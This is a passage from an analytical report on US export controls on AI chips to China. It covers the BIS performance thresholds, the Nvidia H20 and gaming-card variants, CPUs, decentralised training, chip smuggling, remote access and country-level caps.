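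BIS had revised 3A090 mainly to cover chips for training. The H20 shows that the new limits worked quite well for that purpose, but they left an obvious gap for inference. heise reports that Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips but by early 2025 were said to be ordering more H20s to run DeepSeek's models.

### A licence requirement without numbers

The US government restricted exports of the H20 without amending the BIS thresholds. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing that on 9 April 2025 the government had told the company it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies with headquarters there. The requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune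 (2025) reports that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

When BIS created a control on hardware for supercomputers in China in October 2022, it gave itself the power to tell a company directly that certain exports need a licence, without first changing the general rule. The control defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s running at their peak 64-bit speed would reach the 64-bit threshold.

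A direct notice is quick, and it allowed the government to act on memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, the two features that the published thresholds ignored. But the notice used the H20 as its standard, and nobody outside the government could tell which mixes of memory and interconnect bandwidth would count as an equivalent "combination". Taken literally, the wording would also cover Nvidia's Grace, a server CPU, because its link to AI chips carries 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H20's NVLink.

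The notice also made the published limits a less reliable guide for designers. Nvidia had built the H20 to comply with them and, as Nvidia (2025) reported in May, took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. That summer, as part of a trade truce with China, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, according to Fortune (2025).

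### A ceiling for case-by-case review

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some controlled chips going to China. An export qualifies for this review only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips within the limits. The table compares these and two newer Nvidia chips with the limits, using the makers' specifications.

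| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Blackwell Ultra | about 59,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Rubin | at least 140,000 | 19,200 | No |

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) supports the H200's TPP score by citing a calculation in which 750 H100s or H200s have a total of 12 million TPP, or 16,000 each.

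The MI325X is less than half a per cent below the TPP limit of 21,000. BIS seems to have chosen that limit to let this chip through, much as officials in 2000 set the limit for computers just above the fastest models the industry was about to sell.

An exporter has to calculate a chip's TPP at every bit length, because the highest result counts. At 8 bits, Blackwell Ultra is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, which would give it a TPP of about 40,000. But its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, so its TPP is about 59,000 at 4 bits, even though the speed is multiplied by 4 instead of 8.

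BIS's definition of memory bandwidth covers ordinary graphics memory as well as HBM, so a designer gains nothing by replacing one with the other. If a chip reaches some of its memory over a link, that bandwidth must be counted as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory in its package and its peak power consumption, but the rule sets no limits on these.

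The conditions now determine much of what the 2023 rule determined through numerical thresholds. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Sales to China and Macau are capped at half of American sales, measured in TPP from the product's launch to the date of the application. If a company has delivered 400,000 H200s to American customers, it can seek permission to send up to 200,000 to China, which together would have as much arithmetic speed as 1.3 million H20s.

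This cap reverses the incentive behind the A800, the H800 and the H20. A controlled chip sold only in China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. Exporters also have to explain any change to a product's specifications since its launch.

The American laboratory that tests each shipment must do so in the United States, on samples it picks itself. The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a company can't use it to ship H200s straight from a factory in Taiwan to China. The exporter must also rule out military uses and describe the site's security. A recipient that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement before giving the weights of models trained on them to users not named in the licence application.

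Each of these conditions closes a gap that a performance limit alone would leave. But an engineer could check a performance limit from a datasheet, while checking these conditions depends on sales records, laboratories and promises by the recipient, and an application that meets them all can still fail.

### What a drafter has to decide

Before publishing a definition, a drafter can work out the best chip it would still allow. Under the 2022 text, that was a chip with unlimited arithmetic speed and links just below 600 gigabytes per second. Under the 2023 text, it was a chip with a TPP just below 2,400, a die of about 750 square millimetres, and unlimited memory bandwidth and link speed. Nvidia's H800 and H20, respectively, are close to these descriptions. Nvidia's engineers didn't need a legal loophole, and someone at BIS could have predicted both chips from the draft and a datasheet.

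The exercise suggests using several measures, because designers can get around a single measure by improving everything else. How the tests are joined matters as much as their number. A chip that fails one test escapes an "and" rule, but an "or" rule still catches it if it passes another. However, an "or" rule with only one measure on each side can cover the wrong products. Read literally, the April 2025 notice would have covered Grace in this way.

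A drafter could avoid this by combining each test with a low floor on arithmetic. A rule could cover any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with both a TPP of at least 1,600 and memory bandwidth of at least 4,000 gigabytes per second. The second part would cover the H20 but not Grace or the RTX 5090, which have much slower memory. Nvidia could respond with a chip whose memory runs at 3,900 gigabytes per second, so the drafter would have to set the bandwidth threshold low enough that a chip just below it is no longer attractive for inference. A memory test alone would miss processors like Groq's first chip, which keeps its data on the processor itself and so has hardly any memory bandwidth of the kind that BIS measures.

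Every extra measure makes mistakes more likely. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned its old formula for computers in 2006, one complaint was that the calculation had become complicated "with no offsetting benefit to national security". In February 2025, BIS had to correct the text of 3A090 less than a month after publishing the rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Three measures that companies can read off a datasheet (arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links) are probably manageable, but the area of each die is harder for an outsider to check.

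Whether the numbers should rise over time depends on how large a lead the government wants. The figure of 4,800 was 96% of the A100's score but is less than 4% of Rubin's. If it stays unchanged, the gap between the best chips in the world and the best chips that China can freely buy grows with every generation. The government intended the gap to grow. One commenter on the 2022 rule quoted Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, as rejecting the older "sliding scale approach" of staying a couple of generations ahead in favour of "as large a lead as possible".

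The January 2026 rule moved part of the way back towards the sliding scale. Its TPP ceiling of 21,000 is at most 15% of Rubin's TPP, and the H20 had 15% of the H100's, so the new ceiling is no more generous relative to Nvidia's best chip than the H20 was. But it is almost nine times the H20's TPP. That increase matters little if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, but a great deal if the aim is to keep a particular capability out of reach.

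A fixed limit eventually covers ordinary products, as the computing speed limits of the 1990s did. BIS exempted many processors outside data centres in 2023 partly to keep the control from covering more and more of them over time. It has also promised to review the thresholds regularly. A formula that raised them automatically, for instance to a set percentage of the performance of the fastest chip on sale, would be more predictable for companies. But it would also let chip designers determine how quickly the control loosened, since one very fast new product would release a whole class of older ones.

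Peak performance is a better basis for a legal definition than real performance, because it is a property of the chip and an exporter can calculate it in a minute. Real performance would be a better guide to what a chip can do, but it also depends on the model, the software and the engineers, as DeepSeek's work with the H800 shows. A seller who wanted a low score could run the test badly.

BIS's measure of peak performance still relies on the seller. The score is supposed to be the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes is the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Companies usually want to advertise high speeds, but a company that designs a chip to stay under a threshold has a reason to publish a low figure. The laboratory tests in the January 2026 rule are a sensible response, and BIS could require them for any chip within, say, 10% of a limit.

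TPP has another weakness that will grow as AI uses shorter numbers. A TPP of 2,370 allows about 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but 592 trillion at 4 bits. The H20's generation has no special support for 4-bit arithmetic, but a successor with the same TPP could have it, and would then serve 4-bit models up to twice as fast when many users share the chip. A drafter who cares about inference could count 4-bit operations as 8-bit operations, which would put Blackwell Ultra's TPP at about 119,000.

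The last choice is how to treat chips close to the limit. With a sharp limit, a chip 1% above it faces a presumption of denial while a chip 1% below it needs no permission, so sellers can gain a lot from small design changes. A band just below the limit, in which sellers only have to notify BIS, reduces this difference in treatment and shows the government who is buying. It also gives the government time to object before chips leave the country, whereas a government notice like the one in April 2025 can't stop chips that have already shipped.

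But the band also has a lower edge, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below it, even though crossing it would have meant only a 25-day wait and the risk of an objection. Perhaps that risk was enough to deter customers planning large orders. The remedy may be to extend the band much further down, so that every data-centre chip with a TPP above 1,600 requires notice, whatever its density. BIS would then have learned of the H20 from its first large order. Sellers would have more forms to fill in, but one notice per purchase order is a small burden for a product that costs thousands of dollars and sells by the thousand.

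## Deciding the borderline cases

The US rules exempt most gaming cards but not the fastest, and a few server CPUs also exceed the limits in 3A090. A common summary, that the rules cover data-centre chips and exempt gaming hardware, leaves out these cases. How a rule treats such processors determines how much ordinary hardware it covers and how much AI computing power a buyer can assemble without permission.

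### The data-centre test

The text of 3A090, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised it in January 2025, exempts a chip that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. The exemption changes the treatment of chips going to China as follows.

| TPP | Chip for data centres | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |
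| 1,600 up to 4,800 | Licence, notice or neither, depending on performance density | Outside 3A090 |
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Notice to BIS, which can still demand a licence |

In the middle row, whether a chip needs a licence can depend on how it is marketed. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* calculates a score of 1,936 for the L4, a small Nvidia data-centre chip. Its die measures only 294 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.6, and it needs a licence for China. If Nvidia sold the same processor only on a gaming card, 3A090 would not apply to it.

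The word "or" makes the test stricter than it may look. A company can't escape the control by advertising a data-centre design to gamers, and a gaming design comes under the control if its maker also promotes it for data centres. But the test depends on what the product was intended for, not how the buyer uses it. If someone builds a data centre by installing 10,000 exempt gaming cards in a warehouse, the cards remain exempt. The note also doesn't specify whose marketing counts. If an independent server builder advertises racks of gaming cards to AI companies, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the cards are now "marketed" for data centres.

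When the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the exemption in 2023, it treated the boundary as provisional and asked for suggestions on how to exempt more chips that raise no concerns about large-scale training.

### A notice that suits bulk buyers better than gamers

A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more is a controlled chip, and a gaming PC that contains one is a controlled computer. Instead of applying for a licence, the seller can use Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), the exception with a 25-day notice that also covers weaker data-centre chips. The 2023 rule describes NAC as for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities".

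The November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the notice to include the chip's TPP, its performance density, and a datasheet or other document that shows how the company designs and markets it. The seller can base the quantity in the notice on expected future sales, but needs a purchase order for each shipment. The same procedure applies to companies headquartered in China, wherever the goods are going. For certain other countries, a companion exception requires a purchase order but no notice.

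According to Kelley Drye's *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, BIS warned sellers in December 2023 not to expect routine approval after 25 days, because it would review each transaction for national security concerns.

A further condition makes the exception nearly useless for shops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* limits each notice to one end user and does not allow a distributor to be a party. To supply 10,000 Chinese gamers, a manufacturer would need their names in advance and would have to file 10,000 notices, whereas a single notice could cover 10,000 cards for one company's own server room.

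So the exception for consumer products works better for a bulk buyer than for consumers. This makes some sense, because BIS would want to examine a bulk order and can refuse it. But gamers, who pose hardly any risk, lose access to the card in practice.

### The gaming cards in practice

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card when BIS wrote the 2023 rule, performs 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Tom's Hardware multiplies this by 8 to get a TPP of 5,280, which is 10% above the limit, and concludes that Nvidia could no longer ship the card to China. PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* notes that it was the first gaming card on the restricted list. Both describe the practical result well, but exporters could still legally send the card to a named end user after giving notice or with a licence.

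Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D for China, cutting AI arithmetic by just over 9%, which was enough to bring the score below 4,800. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* reports that Nvidia reduced the number of cores and the power draw while leaving gaming performance mostly intact. The card was exempt, and PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* reports that it could go on sale in China.

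The RTX 5090 is further above the limit. Without sparsity, its advertised 4-bit speed halves to 1,676 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 1,676 × 4 ≈ 6,700. The score is the same at 8 and 16 bits because the speed halves each time the length doubles. The speeds given earlier for this card are half as high because they assume 32-bit running totals, but TPP depends only on the length of the numbers multiplied, so the faster mode sets the score. To get below 4,800, Nvidia had to cut the card's AI arithmetic speed by at least 28%. SlashGear reports that it launched the RTX 5090D, which has a lower AI arithmetic speed, for China in early 2025.

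This time the published limit did not settle whether the card could be sold. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* reported that new US restrictions had also halted sales of the RTX 5090D, along with the H20. In August 2025 Nvidia released another version, the RTX 5090D V2. Peddie, in *Second best not good enough says China*, explains that Nvidia cut its memory from 32 GB to 24 GB to comply with the US controls.

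That change would not affect a card's status under the published text of 3A090, because neither TPP nor performance density depends on memory. The most likely explanation is that the government had begun to apply a memory limit to gaming cards, perhaps through direct notices like the one it sent Nvidia about the H20 in April 2025. The wording that Nvidia disclosed doesn't quite fit this explanation, though, because the RTX 5090 has less than half the H20's memory bandwidth. If unpublished limits do apply, someone who relied on the control list alone would have got the legal status of the RTX 5090D wrong.

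Cutting memory is a rather effective way to separate gaming from AI. Asia Times quotes a Chinese columnist who thinks most gamers would not notice the difference at the common 4K resolution, but hobbyists who train or run AI models at home would. The 25 GB 4-bit model from the earlier example fits on an RTX 5090 but not on a V2.

China itself then stopped granting import permits for the V2 on 15 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, which cites the Financial Times. Peddie reports that the ban applies to this model alone.

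| Card | TPP | US requirement for sale to China | Position in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | Notice for each end user, or a licence | Not officially on sale |
| RTX 4090D | Under 4,800 | None under 3A090 | Free to enter under the 2023 rule |
| RTX 5090 | About 6,700 | Notice for each end user, or a licence | Not officially on sale |
| RTX 5090D | Presumably under 4,800 | Exempt on paper, but reportedly barred in 2025 | Sales halted |
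| RTX 5090D V2 | Presumably under 4,800 | Designed to comply | No import permits since 15 May 2026 |
| RTX 5080 | Under 4,800 | None under 3A090 | Still on sale, according to Asia Times |

The licence route for the RTX 4090 and 5090 has become easier in principle. Under its January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case for "commodities" below its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, whether or not they are data-centre chips. The RTX 5090 is far below both limits. But the policy's conditions, including laboratory tests in the United States and checks on the recipient's own customers, make sense for a cloud company but not for a shop.

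The exemption also does not help the fastest cards when the buyer is a Chinese company's foreign branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the agency's recent guidance on such buyers applies to every chip in the upper tier, 3A090.a, and to products that contain one. By its score, the RTX 5090 is in that tier.

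The Next Web reports that Chinese AI companies had been using the V2, a card for gamers and 3D animators, while they could not get H200s. It is hard to know how many they bought. But they were substituting a gaming card for AI chips, which the exemption was supposed to make unattractive, even though Nvidia had already weakened the card twice for the Chinese market.

### CPUs that cross the line

BIS seems to have included CPUs in 3A090 by accident. The entry lists the kinds of chips it covers, such as graphics processors, neural processors and application-specific chips, but it does not list CPUs, which do appear in the list for a weaker control that BIS updated at the same time. CSET infers that BIS either did not mean to cover CPUs or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for years. However, the 3A090 list only gives examples, so a CPU that exceeds the thresholds still needs a licence.

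CSET looked for such CPUs in a collection of more than 900 AI chip products. Tesla's D1 and three models of Tachyum's Prodigy, all of which CSET classes as CPUs, appeared to need a full licence for export to China. Another 13, all from Intel's Xeon line for data centres, appeared to require only a notice. These are estimates from datasheets and news articles, and CSET could not always find the die area needed for the density test.

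Server CPUs can fall under the controls because their makers have added matrix units for AI. The 64-core example from earlier performs 197 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 3,150. Because it is a server processor, the exemption for other chips does not apply. If its dies total between roughly 530 and 1,970 square millimetres, its density puts it in the notice tier. With a smaller total area, it would need a full licence.

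A CPU's score under the formula also depends on which of its clock rates is used. The example scores 3,150 at 3 billion cycles per second, but if its guaranteed base rate were 2 billion, it would score 2,100 at that rate. With a total die area of 1,000 square millimetres, the seller would have to notify BIS in the first case but could ship without notifying it in the second. CSET used the faster rate and asked BIS to issue a standard.

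BIS can carve CPUs out of the control or keep them in, and CSET sets out the consequences of each without choosing.

Almost nobody trains AI models on CPUs, but a BIS exemption for them could still lead to more training. China would get more processors for running models and could save more of its AI chips for training.

If BIS keeps CPUs with matrix units under the rule, CSET expects Intel and AMD to sell China versions without those units. Intel has done something similar before, when it disabled a feature for processing lists of numbers on a 2021 line of PC processors, first through built-in software and later by physically altering the chips. The American companies would keep the sales and Chinese buyers would get ordinary CPUs, which is close to the rule's purpose.

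CSET is more worried about how Chinese customers would react. Even a control on a few top CPUs could make them fear losing access to all American CPUs, and they could turn to Loongson, T-Head or HiSilicon. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China. Losing much of that would leave Intel with less to spend on research, while its Chinese competitors would have more.

But the 27% includes everything Intel sells, even PC processors that the control does not cover, so it measures Intel's dependence on China rather than the revenue the rule puts at risk. CSET's two predictions are also in tension. If Intel can comply by switching off one feature, a Chinese bank that needs CPUs for its database has little reason to change supplier. It might switch anyway out of distrust, but the controls on AI chips might make it distrust American suppliers just as much.

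CSET recommends three additions if BIS keeps its export controls on CPUs. The first is the standard for calculating performance. The second is a warning sign for foundries that does not depend on HBM, which few CPUs have. The third is for BIS to look at licences for processor designs and instruction sets, because most CPUs rely on technology from Intel, AMD, Arm or suppliers of the RISC-V standard. A country that could license a core with powerful matrix units would have less need to import the finished chip.

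BIS has partly met the request about foundries, because the presumption it introduced in January 2025 covers advanced logic chips with or without HBM. For chips without HBM, the transistor limit for overcoming the presumption rises from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The rules leave the larger question open, because BIS reissued the list of covered processors in the January 2025 rule without adding or exempting CPUs, and its January 2026 licensing policy does not distinguish between types of processor.

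The current position, that CPUs are covered because nobody has decided otherwise, is the hardest to defend. A reasonable compromise would be to give CPUs the same exemption as gaming cards. This would exempt server processors like the example, whose AI performance is modest, but keep controls on any CPU with a TPP above 4,800. It would also give China some additional capacity for inference.

### Whether many weak chips can replace a few strong ones

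Exempting a type of processor does not undermine a narrow rule if buyers cannot combine thousands of the chips. Combining them for training is difficult mainly because the chips normally work in lockstep. *Agora* (2026) explains that every copy of the model starts a step with identical weights, works on its own share of the data, exchanges corrections with the others and applies the same update. No copy can begin the next step until the slowest has finished.

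Because the chips work in lockstep, one breakdown can also interrupt the whole training run. Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty chips or memory. If a developer replaced each AI chip with five gaming cards, and each card failed as often as an AI chip, they could expect an interruption roughly every 37 minutes.

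In ordinary training, the copies of the model exchange corrections after every step. Researchers have developed newer methods in which each site trains its own copy for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their accumulated changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that this often cuts the need for synchronisation by a factor of up to 500, which could make an ordinary internet connection fast enough.

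For a model with 72 billion weights, one set of changes at 16 bits per weight is 144 GB, which takes 19 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after each one, they spend less than 1% of their time calculating. If they exchange changes only after every 500 steps, they calculate for 83 minutes and then communicate for 19, so they spend about 81% of their time calculating. Compressing the changes would raise that share further.

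However, each site needs a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per weight during training, 72 billion weights take up 1,152 GB, which takes 15 H100s or 36 RTX 5090s to hold. The chips within a site still have to exchange data constantly, so the new methods help someone who owns several small clusters much more than someone who owns one gaming card.

Another approach does let small participants join in, because each one holds only a few layers of the model and passes its results to the next. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) points out that slow links matter less for this method as models grow. A layer with n inputs and n outputs takes about 2n² operations per token but passes on only n numbers, so doubling n quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the traffic.

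Several groups have now trained models in these ways.

| Run | Weights | How the participants worked together |
|---|---|---|
| Public run of 2025 | 7.5 billion | Each held some of the layers |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants over the internet |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants over the internet; still running in March 2026 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone could join over the internet |
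| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | Clusters on a network of one gigabit per second |

The first figure comes from *Unextractable Protocol Models* and the next three from *Covenant-72B* (2026). *Covenant-72B* describes its run as substantially larger, in size and compute, than any earlier one on globally distributed hardware. *DiLoCoX* (2025) had a bigger model but describes clusters linked by slow networks rather than volunteers around the world.

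A model's number of weights is a poor measure of how many operations its training takes, because that also depends on how much text the model processes. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took 6 × 10²² operations, about one eight-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A model with 72 billion weights would take 4.3 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens, so training it on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V3 used would take only about 1.3% of the operations estimated for Grok 4.

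*Covenant-72B* reports results competitive with those of comparable models trained in ordinary data centres, including some of Meta's Llama models. The paper attributes the remaining differences mainly to the data and training recipe, and suggests that the method will work at the largest scale, though nobody has tested this. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that projects of this kind have mostly tried to show that the approach works at all, rather than to achieve the best performance.

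These projects are also weaker evidence about gaming cards than one might expect, because a participant in a run spread over the internet can contribute a server full of H100s. The clearest example with consumer hardware is much smaller. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a run that volunteers finished in 22 days and that would have taken more than three months on eight V100s, an older Nvidia AI chip. The volunteers' combined hardware was equivalent to about 33 V100s.

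Decentralised training makes a large run easier to hide from satellites and reduces the value of limiting the links between chips. But it does not reduce the total number of operations, so a developer still needs about as many chips as for centralised training, or somewhat more. Rules that restrict the chips themselves therefore remain mostly effective.

### How far exempt hardware can go

The most powerful gaming card that the published rule exempts has a TPP just below 4,800, so it performs at most 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's recent gaming cards run at half speed when they keep more accurate running totals. If the exempt card does the same, its limit in that mode is about 150 trillion. The table shows how many such cards it would take to finish a training run in 100 days at 40% of peak speed.

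| Training run | Operations | Exempt cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 billion weights, one trillion tokens | 4.3 × 10²³ | 400–800 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3,200–6,400 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 19,000–39,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 480,000–960,000 |

The figures are optimistic. Gaming cards exchange data over PCIe, which raised the number of cards needed in the earlier comparison with the H100 by about 60%, from 691,000 to about 1.1 million. The developer would also have to deal with small memories and frequent breakdowns. Exempt cards are not a practical substitute for AI chips at the scale of Grok 4. But a single company could buy the few thousand cards needed for a strong model like DeepSeek-V3, though it would need very good engineers to use them.

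The number of exempt cards needed for a given capability will also fall. If the compute required halved every year, the illustrative rate used before, a model as capable as GPT-4 would require between 600 and 1,200 exempt cards after five years. For a government that fears a particular capability, the exemption therefore gets more dangerous each year even if the limit stays the same.

Weaker hardware already competes at running finished models. If a model fits on one card, the cards do not have to communicate, and ten of them can serve ten times as many users as one. Between three and seven exempt cards match the arithmetic speed of one H100. With a model that small, a company with 100,000 exempt cards could run a service that would otherwise need 15,000 to 30,000 H100s, and exporters would not have had to tell BIS about the sales. Server CPUs add to this capacity, although each chip is slower,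 and they have plenty of memory.

The ability of the best model that fits on one gaming card depends on how quickly small models improve. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, twenty times as much as an RTX 5090. If the memory needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as able as one that fills such a server today would fit on a gaming card in a little over four years. If it halved every six months, that would take just over two years. Until then, a rule on AI chips makes it harder to run a copy of the larger model. Afterwards, someone with a gaming card could run a copy of the smaller one, and the rule could only limit how many copies they run.

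Gaming cards just below the limit, bought by the thousand, are the hardware most likely to undermine a narrow rule. Lowering the limit would catch them, but it would also put millions of gamers' purchases under export control. A better remedy is to add a quantity test. BIS could leave the exemption as it is for ordinary sales but require a notice when one end user orders more than, say, 500 cards with a TPP above 1,600. The existing form, with one end user and no distributor, already suits such an order. Animation studios and universities would sometimes have to fill it in. The same test could apply to server CPUs.

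Buyers could respond by splitting an order among several companies or shops. That would take more effort, but the test would work only if BIS could find out who ends up with the cards.

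## Following the chips and the people who use them

An exporter can tell BIS who is buying a chip, but what happens after delivery is mostly hidden. The buyer may pass the chips on to someone who could not have bought them, which is known as diversion, or keep them where they were delivered and rent out their computing power over a network to such a customer. To stop diversion, a government has to know where the chips are, and to control renting, it has to know who is using them.

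### Chips that move after the sale

Nobody keeps public records of smuggled chips, so estimates of their number span a wide range. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the average price of $25,000 used earlier, that many chips would cost $3.5 billion. If they were all H100s in one place, they would almost be enough for the Grok 4 calculation, though smuggled chips presumably go to many buyers and include several models.

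The range is hard to narrow, even with good data on everything else. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) added up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled, made itself or could use remotely. A separate estimate started from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Both estimates were about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

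Subtracting everything else from the total can't reliably give the smuggled share, because a 10% error in the total is 280,000 H100-equivalents, twice the think tank's median estimate for a year of smuggling. ChinaTalk claims to be right only within an order of magnitude, and names smuggling and remote access as the two biggest sources of uncertainty.

Court cases give firmer figures, but only for the smugglers who were caught. In October 2025 Hao Global, a company in Texas, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Justice Department, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips, equivalent to less than 5% of the median estimate for 2024 but almost two-thirds of the lowest. The estimates vary too much to show how much of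 the trade prosecutors are catching.

The best-known suspected case of chip diversion involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a partner of Nvidia. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it sent AI chips to China. No court has found that it diverted chips, and the company says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

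Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. ETV Bharat's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left In 2025 As Company Conducts Internal Probe* (2026) reports that the authorities found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed a crime, although they suspected her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role.

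On 23 November 2026, after criticism from lawmakers and members of the administration, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send these companies anything that falls under US export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any diversion had occurred.

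Experts disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, noted that Commerce left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, he thought the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that the foreign direct product rule already covers these chips. If so, the listing does matter for AI chips, because BIS now applies a presumption of denial to applications it would have reviewed case by case. The omission mainly lets Megaspeed buy weaker foreign-made processors, presumably including the exempt gaming cards discussed above.

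Whatever the investigations find, the case shows that restricting companies by adding their names to a list is slow. Commerce acted about two years after the investigation began, and The Korea Times reports that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Megaspeed's assets had grown about ninety-fold in 2024 alone, to almost $3 billion. A list also depends on the government knowing who is behind each company, since a new company starts with a clean record.

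### Chips that stay put

After the October 2022 export controls, data centres in South-East Asia increasingly rented capacity to Chinese customers, who could then run their models on hardware they were not allowed to import. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

*US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The Russian trade outlet ServerNews gives the underlying figures in H100-equivalents in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

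| | Remote access | China's total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

On these figures, renting would account for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China gains in a year. The institute urged tighter limits on renting, and BIS has since introduced limits. If they work, remote access at the end of 2027 should be well below the forecast of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

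ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at about a fifth in November 2026, though an April estimate, made before the model was rebuilt, was more than a third. The paper also argues that the overall share understates the importance of renting, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. It estimates that a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models is rented, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. The two groups therefore differ more about China's total than about the amount it rents.

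The models themselves also provide some indirect evidence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which exporters may not sell to China. ChinaTalk infers that the companies must have rented or smuggled the chips. The analysis does not show which, and the difference matters because most companies believed that renting was legal.

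Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips anywhere if they are "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. In November 2026, BIS wrote that this wording had always covered a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invited violators to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deals "contestable". BIS had earlier advised that computing as a service fell outside its regulations, so data centre operators had some reason to think remote use was not covered.

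### Limits for whole countries

The Biden administration responded with a plan to limit how many chips most countries could have. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, exporters would have needed a licence or an exception to send AI chips anywhere in the world. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the plan to wartime rationing. The United States and 18 allies would have had almost unrestricted access, and China and the other embargoed countries none.

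Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have had a cap on the combined TPP of the chips that exporters could send. For most of these countries it was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,832, so the cap was worth

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

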